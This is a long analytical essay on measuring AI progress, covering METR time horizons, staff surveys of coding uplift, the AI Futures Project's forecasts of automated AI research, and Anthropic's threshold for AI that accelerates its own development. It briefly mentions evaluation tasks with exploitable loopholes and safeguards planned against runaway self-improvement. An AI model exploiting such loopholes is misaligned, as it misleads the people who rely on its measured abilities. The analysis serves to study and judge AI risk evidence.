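Even if human times were measured perfectly, each doubling of a model's time horizon would not be an equal step in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in time horizons may partly reflect models passing through the range where difficulty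 barely rises.

### Where the tasks run out

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. By January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the historical rate. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. But Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and thinks it is really hard to tell models apart in this range.

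The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks left that the best models fail. Locating the point of 50% success requires tasks on both sides of it. METR's collection had 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve has to extend beyond the data, and a few results or a small choice in the analysis can move the horizon by hours. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the collection and repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or exploitable loopholes. The new horizons mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) described an error in a setting that keeps the fitted curves from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

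In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

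By the time it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was relying mainly on other evidence. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. It based this judgment mostly on a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment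 than at coding.

Even accurate estimates of human hours can exaggerate the difficulty of longer tasks if those tasks can be divided into shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Cotra points out that large software projects are partly like this. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a project that would take one person a month often goes faster when a team divides it up. If a month-long project consists mostly of two-day pieces, a model that can do two-day tasks might complete it, and a rating of 167 hours would exaggerate its difficulty. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested rating such projects by the calendar time a large team would need.

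### A simulated attack and scores converted into hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Because this is a single task with an estimated time, completing it does not establish that a model has a 20-hour horizon. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do for METR's models, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed on a typical 20-hour task about 23% of the time. In ten independent attempts, it would have a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To interpret a success, we therefore need to know how many attempts the model made.

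Partial success is even harder to express in hours. An attacker must get through a network in stages, and some stages take much longer than others, so a model that completes half the stages may have done two hours of the expert's work or fifteen.

For some of its research tasks, Anthropic counts reaching a set score as 4, 8 or 40 hours of human work, depending on the task and the score. This suits tasks without a natural end, such as making a program run faster, but a small difference in score can greatly change the hours credited. On a hypothetical task, a 10-fold speedup might count as 4 hours, a 20-fold speedup as 8 hours, and a 40-fold speedup as 40 hours. A model that achieved a 39-fold speedup would get credit for 8 hours, while one that achieved a 40-fold speedup, which is less than 3% better, would get credit for 40.

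The conversion also assumes that people would improve the program at a certain pace. If a good engineer could reach the top score in 16 hours, a model that matched that score would have done 16 hours of work instead of 40. Unless someone has watched people work on the task for 40 hours, the 40 is an estimate. METR handles its eight-hour machine learning tasks in a similar way, but sets the required score at the average that people achieved in attempts of seven to nine hours. If the score is noisy, a model can also pass the threshold by luck with enough attempts.

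### Why a ten-hour horizon does not save ten hours

A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so someone has to check its work to find the failures. The time saved depends on how long that checking takes and on how long the user would have taken to do the task, which may be very different from the contractor's time used to rate it.

Suppose a model with a ten-hour horizon is given a task rated at ten hours. The user spends 20 minutes writing instructions and 30 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model fails. The two maintainers in the table are 5 and 18 times as fast as the contractor, the ends of the range METR found on its own code.

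| User | Time by hand | Expected time with the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor new to the code | 10 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Maintainer, 5 times as fast | 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Maintainer, 18 times as fast | 33 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | None; 33 minutes lost |

The same model on the same task gives speedups of 1.7×, 1.1× and 0.5×. Users can do better if they learn which tasks the model handles reliably and delegate only those. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so a user who could recognize those tasks would rarely have to redo anything.

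This difference in context may also explain why METR reported rapidly growing horizons in the same year that it found AI slowed experienced developers down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two main models in its 2025 trial, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The developers expected their tasks to take almost two hours without AI. If METR's ratio applied to those tasks, a contractor new to the code might have needed 9 to 33 hours, far beyond the model's horizon. The ratio comes from only a few issues in one organization's code, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

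### Passing the tests and being accepted

METR's horizons also depend on automatic scoring. A program can check whether code gives the right output, but a maintainer might still reject it because the code is hard to read or breaks the project's conventions. In follow-up research, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

A modest rejection rate can greatly shorten a time horizon. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length. The model would then have to pass the tests 83% of the time for half of its attempts to be accepted. On a typical curve of success rate against task length, a model with a ten-hour horizon based on tests alone passes that often only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

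Kwa and colleagues tested whether realistic conditions also slow the trend. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the estimated time horizon is too high for messy work but its growth rate is about right. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same holds when a person has to judge the result.

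More recent tests used work that people wanted done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Both results are reasons not to treat a long time horizon on coding tasks as a measure of how much professional work a model can take over.

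*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's method implies. Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long.

That gap probably has several causes. Naam inferred the longer horizons in the comparison from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so they are not METR measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

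Much of the gap could also come from whose hours the ratings describe. If OpenAI's ratings assume a researcher who already knows the code, while METR's assume a newcomer, the contractors' working times, which were 5 to 18 times longer, would account for most of the 33-fold difference. Messier work, stricter standards and errors in the estimates would then have to explain a remaining factor of about 2 to 7.

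## How speedup figures enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting when AI will take over a kind of work requires some measure of its progress so far. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, began using how much AI speeds up programmers as that measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated this speedup to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

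The group's model previously relied on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw two problems with this. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The three forecasters find it easier to say what speedup would amount to automation, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure. Each of them now combines three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and they give uplift the most weight.

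### From a speedup to a date

Coding uplift here means the speedup factor for software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because a speedup of 1× means that AI gives no help. Going from 1.1× to 1.2× therefore doubles the help, although the engineers work only 9% faster than before. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at automation and *D* is the doubling time in months, then

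months to automation = *D* · log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a 2× speedup today, a 20× speedup when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, meaning the speedup minus 1. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting the count in August 2026, these estimates imply that the Automated Coder will arrive in May 2028.

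All three of Kokotajlo's inputs are judgments. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated the 1.04× from METR's second developer trial as a rough lower bound, because selection effects had probably lowered that trial's results. Kokotajlo also considered a 4× average from an Anthropic staff survey in April and a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research labor as a whole 1.7 times as productive. The table changes one input at a time.

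| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04× | 8.9 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 1.2× | 6.6 | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4× | 2.7 | 13 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Automation requires 32× | 5.0 | 25 |

Using the low end of METR's trial would put automation in the spring of 2030, while using the estimates from Anthropic's staff would put it in September 2027. Halving the estimate of today's extra speed delays the date by one doubling time, or 5 months. The uplift at automation matters less. The group's full model gives 32×, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead lowered to allow for AI doing some coding less efficiently than people, but using 32× would delay the date by less than four months.

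A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post asked why any speedup of human coders should show that a company could do without them. The definition partly answers this. If AI makes engineers 20 times faster, a company that gave up the AI would keep only 5% of its output, so it would rather fire the engineers than give up the AI once the AI could produce more than 5% alone. But surveys of engineers' speed don't measure what the AI can produce alone. If the AI made engineers 20 times faster but couldn't decide what to build, the company would still need the engineers.

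### Whether a steady bias cancels out

The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Staff reported a 1.25× speedup with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and a 4× speedup with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The part of the speedup above 1× rose twelvefold in about seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think staff probably overestimate their speedup, but argue that the growth would still be rapid unless this bias has increased significantly.

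That argument works if staff exaggerate the extra speed by a constant factor. If they always report three times the true extra speed, the true speedups were 1.08× and 2×, and the extra speed still grew twelvefold. But if they overestimate by 20% how long the work would have taken by hand, they inflate the whole speedup by a factor of 1.2, not just the extra speed. That changes the growth rate of the extra speed, even though the bias is constant.

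| Bias in both surveys | True speedup with Sonnet 4.5 | True speedup with Mythos Preview | Doubling time of extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25× | 4× | 2.0 months |
| Extra speed 3 times too high | 1.08× | 2× | 2.0 months |
| Whole speedup 1.2 times too high | 1.04× | 3.33× | 1.2 months |
| Whole speedup 1.5 times too high | 0.83× | 2.67× | Undefined |

Correcting for the exaggeration makes growth look faster. Dividing both speedups by 1.2 shrinks the earlier extra speed from 0.25 to 0.04, but the later one only from 3 to 2.33. With the factor of 1.5 from METR's 2025 trial, the earlier speedup becomes a slowdown, so its extra speed is negative, and exponential growth can't turn a negative number into a positive one. The estimated doubling time therefore depends heavily on a small early figure that nobody measured precisely.

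METR's 2025 trial is also evidence against a bias that multiplies the extra speed by a constant factor, which is the type the argument depends on. Developers in the trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and such a bias can't turn a slowdown into a speedup. The bias might take another form when AI does help, but people's errors about how long work takes generally affect the whole speedup, not just the extra speed.

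A bias that grew between the surveys would have the opposite effect. If staff estimated their speedup correctly in the earlier survey but reported twice the true figure in the later one, the real rise was from 1.25× to 2×, and the doubling time was 3.5 months. A growing bias is plausible, because task substitution probably increases as AI makes more tasks quick to do.

The unadjusted survey figures also give an implausible forecast. Starting from 4× in April and doubling every two months, the extra speed would have reached the level for automation in September 2026, a month after the update appeared, or in July if corrected for a steady 20% exaggeration. None of the three authors gave more than about a 10% chance of automation before January 2027, so they didn't take the figures at face value.

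Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in general capability, so they replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached that capability. This stretches the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that the speedup grows more slowly. The result is close to an extrapolation from the earlier survey alone. If the extra speed was 0.25 in September 2025 and doubled every 5 months, the speedup would have been just over 2× by August 2026.

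### Comparing different groups of staff

A growth rate also requires two comparable surveys. The 1.25× is a median among staff selected because they were among the top 30 users of Claude Code, while the 4× is a geometric mean. A few very large answers can raise a geometric mean well above the median. For example, if five people answer 1×, 1.1×, 1.25×, 3× and 10×, the median is 1.25× and the geometric mean is 2.1×. A forecaster who treated those two figures as growth over time would conclude that the gain over 1× had more than quadrupled, from 0.25 to 1.1, even though both figures came from the same answers.

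Selecting heavy users probably has the opposite effect. They tend to report larger gains, so the typical employee's speedup in September 2025 may have been below 1.25×. If the later survey covered a broader group, growth was faster than it seems. Without the individual answers, we can't tell which distortion is larger.

Changes in the questions can also look like growth. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a staff survey about using its models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the granularity of the questions, the framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

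*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12×. A rise from 4× to 12× over seven months gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost twice that between the two earlier surveys. Growth may have slowed, but the comparison is again loose, because Cotra applies the 12× to research labor in general and the group had used the 4× for coding.

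### The August forecasts

The full AI Futures Model lets the doubling time change. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and it includes changes in computing power, the number of human researchers and how much AI speeds up its own development. The uplift estimates set the model's present state and how fast that state is changing, and the model then calculates when AI can do all the coding. The model's developers adjusted its results by judgment to get their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

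| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple formula's result. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that quarter, before the group used uplift as an anchor. Adding uplift therefore didn't change the forecast much, and the group described the overall change in August as small.

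Lifland's median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, although both had access to the same surveys. Lifland allowed extra time for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. An earlier version of the model predicted a similar milestone for December 2028. Lifland gave 2030 at the time, and now thinks that was closer to the truth. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

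Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement would be stronger evidence if three groups had chosen the inputs without knowing each other's results. The revenue method requires a guess about how much the leading AI company will earn when coding is automated. It also requires a judgment about revenue growth, and the authors chose a median of five- to sevenfold a year because they expect Anthropic's recent tenfold growth to slow. They admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs to confirm their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing the uplift inputs.

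Kokotajlo also compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But one of the graded quantities is AI's effect on research speed, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of that effect at the start of the scenario. An error in estimating this uplift can therefore affect the comparison as well as the model.

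### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

In November the group moved its forecasts much further. The main reason had previously been a survey, but this time Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a new METR report influenced them most. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that most of the current acceleration was due to AI.

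METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 this score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

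This design compares a company's recent progress with its own past, so nobody has to report how fast they work or imagine how long a task would have taken by hand. But it can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, is a guess. It depends on a judgment about how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI, which is again a counterfactual that nobody observed.

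Lifland, Halstead and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. METR's main estimate is an acceleration of 1.9×, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR's estimates ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the same 80% share would put AI's contribution between about 1.1× and 2.5×. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4×, which would give a contribution of 1.3×. If AI accounts for only half of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, its contribution is 1.45×.

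### How far the forecasts moved

Before the report, Kokotajlo expected progress sooner than the other authors but gave only a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now think the milestone will likely be reached in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both milestones go beyond the Automated Coder, so we can't measure the change by subtracting the new dates from the August ones.

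Several methods contributed to the new forecasts.

| What the authors extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7× acceleration today | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| How much research uplift each point of capability adds | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
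| Staff's own reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

Self-reported uplift gives the latest date in the table, so the 2027 forecast can't result just from believing enthusiastic employees. The authors warn that self-reports may be too optimistic, but also that an exponential curve may be too conservative because it ignores how automation speeds up later progress. In the method based on capability points, accepting the self-reports likewise gives the later date, December 2027. As with the staff surveys, a lower estimate of AI's past contribution makes growth look faster, so assuming that AI contributed almost nothing a year ago moves the date earlier, to July.

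The February 2027 date has a particular weakness because it comes only from simulations with a 1.7× acceleration by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance. If the model was right and the world took an unusual path, keeping only those simulations is a sensible way to update the forecast. But if the outcome was unexpected because the model left something out, those simulations may be wrong about what comes next. The forecasters explored several explanations for the model's failure without reaching strong conclusions.

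They published within a week of METR's report because they considered the matter urgent. They say the modeling might contain errors, but think it very unlikely that these would undermine their main conclusions.

One report can also affect a forecast in two ways. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the METR report, taken at face value, shows that AI research is closer to full automation than expected and is getting there faster. In the simple coding model, changing today's uplift from 2× to 4× and the doubling time from 5 to 3.5 months would shorten the wait from 21 months to about 9. If both changes come from the same mistaken estimate, the second adds no independent support for the earlier date.

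### Objections to the new evidence

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work. Anyone who uses the 80% figure still has to trust METR's judgment of evidence they haven't seen.

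In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another cause for the acceleration, large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering. Coding agents weren't yet good enough, so nobody credited them with that change. The growth of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have gained from this training later than OpenAI did.

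If a one-time improvement in training explains the whole acceleration in late 2025, AI assistance contributed little to it and the 1.7× estimate is far too high. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration, but thinks AI is the main reason for today's faster pace. Benchmark scores alone can't yet show which explanation is right, because they would rise faster from late 2025 under either one. Over the next year, the trend should stay at its new slope if the cause was a one-time improvement in training, but steepen as the models improve if the cause was AI assistance.

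dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump in capability with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. If AI accounts for 80% of that extra growth, its contribution is about 1.5×. The August forecast depended on a similar choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had treated Mythos Preview as ahead of the trend, which made the doubling time longer. If it instead marked the start of a faster trend, their correction removed real growth.

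Naam objects that agents do far worse on real work than such forecasts imply. The original *AI 2027* scenario implies 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as those Naam calculated from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted. These findings mainly challenge forecasts based on time horizons, which the group had already given less weight than uplift. But agents' continued failure at many short tasks is also hard to reconcile with full automation of research within a few months.

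### A forecaster who moved less

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and asks whether they should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate less weight partly because it added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. Someone who believed those statements would have shortened their forecast months earlier and had less reason to change it in November. His reasoning relies more on the companies' accounts, which have weaknesses that METR's assessment was meant to address. A forecaster who distrusted both the companies and METR's guess about AI's share would have changed their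 forecast even less, and would probably still expect a later date.

The disagreement about probability is fairly small, since "likely" and "somewhat below 50%" could differ by only ten or twenty percentage points. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in an exponential growth rate can greatly change when things happen, so a plan should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 but not depend on that date.

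## How speedup figures enter companies' risk thresholds

AI companies use uplift figures to decide whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. The 4× figure that the AI Futures Project considered in its forecasts first appeared in Anthropic's explanation of why Claude Mythos Preview had not reached such a threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

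Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. A model meets the threshold if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one.

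Anthropic sees danger in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's August 2026 report as calling a doubled pace a "potential early warning". In the scenario that worries Anthropic most, AI research speeds up so much that one year brings an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company plans to have much better security against theft, complete logs of critical AI development, with AI checking them for problems, and more systematic tests of model behavior.

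Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so Anthropic would not cross the threshold by doubling its pace of progress through hiring people or buying more chips. Doubling everyone's productivity wouldn't be enough either, because Anthropic expects the pace of progress to rise by much less than productivity does. Before comparing a survey of staff productivity with the threshold, someone therefore has to work out how much extra progress the extra productivity brings.

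Anthropic used to rely more on automated research tasks, because a model that failed them was probably far from automating research. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all of them, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that a model fell short. The remaining evidence was trends in benchmark scores, which are noisy and describe the past, and reports from staff, which Anthropic calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

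### The survey about Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it surveyed 16 staff members. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700% (1.3× to 8×), with a mean of 152% (2.5×).

In its risk report that month, Anthropic relied mainly on another question in the survey, about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

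The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff were told at the start that the questionnaire was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The crucial question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so it would not have caught any misunderstandings among the other eleven that made the model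 look weaker.

So the survey was probably biased in both directions. Staff may have overstated how productive AI made them, as people often do, while the framing and the follow-up may have led them to understate its ability to replace a colleague. These errors don't cancel, because they affect answers to different questions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still accelerate greatly if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

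### The 4× figure for Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up discussions with the respondents would lower these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold any this time.

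Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. Anthropic wrote that it took this result seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model, but it did not publish the question or the number of respondents in that system card.

Two months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described what was probably the same survey. In March, 130 people from across the company's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That condition was meant to exclude task substitution, but respondents still had to imagine what they would have worked on without AI.

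Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4×. It noted that many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition, and that METR had found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

The reported gain appears to have risen by about 60% since Opus 4.6, from 2.5× to 4×. The earlier figure is an arithmetic mean, which high answers inflate, so using the same kind of average for both would show a larger rise. But the first survey had only 16 respondents, so a few unusually enthusiastic or skeptical people could have changed its result considerably.

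### Why Anthropic concluded that progress had not doubled

Benchmarks also suggested that progress had sped up. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysis placed the start of the faster trend. Most of that range is above the required 2×, although much of it depends on one model's uncertain score. Anthropic had to show that AI was not responsible for a doubling in the pace of progress.

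Anthropic interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify, and they confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but it withheld the details from the public because they would reveal its research. The interviews also rely on judgments about what people would have achieved without AI. These judgments could give AI too little credit, since researchers may prefer to attribute a breakthrough to their own ideas.

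Anthropic also argued that the faster trend reflected how quickly it had built Mythos Preview, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, in a critique for Redwood Research, considers this backward because if weaker models had already accelerated the work, a stronger one should accelerate it more.

Anthropic addressed the survey separately. It reasoned that staff who are four times as productive don't make progress four times as fast, because they also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Using its own estimates of how progress depends on researchers' output, it calculated that progress had sped up by less than 2×. A 2× speedup would require a productivity uplift of about 40×, roughly ten times what staff reported. Anthropic also mentioned that when it investigated staff's early claims of major contributions by the model, the contributions turned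 out to be smaller than claimed.

Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was its staff's direct experience. They had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In one example, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepted two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations. It ran a simple test only when the user asked for one, and the test settled the question.

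Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their research. It doesn't depend on anyone estimating time saved, but outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic admits it is hard to explain. The company was also less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### How much progress 4× would buy

Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4× meant. It might mean only that staff's current tasks would take four times as long without AI, or it might mean a 4× serial labor acceleration, as if everyone did everything four times as fast. He thought the second very unlikely. With low confidence, he guessed that the acceleration was 1.55× overall and 1.75× for research engineering alone. He believed well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the overall figure closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

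If he came to believe that serial labor acceleration was 4×, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from about four years away to 1.3.

To convert labor into progress, Greenblatt uses a simple model:

research progress = *L*^*a* · *C*^(1 − *a*)

*L* is the serial labor acceleration, *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases, and *a* measures how much progress depends on labor. His best guess for *a* is 0.55. If AI speeds up the staff but brings no extra computing power, *C* is 1 and research progress is *L*^*a*.

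Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Therefore

overall progress = (2/3) · *L*^*a* + 1/3

If labor accelerates 4×, 4^0.55 is about 2.14, so overall AI progress would be (2/3) · 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76 times as fast, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the overall speedup for each exponent.

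| Serial labor acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.24× |
| 4× | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
| 40× | 2.35× | 5.4× | 9.1× |
| Labor acceleration needed for 2× progress | 21× | 5.3× | 3.7× |

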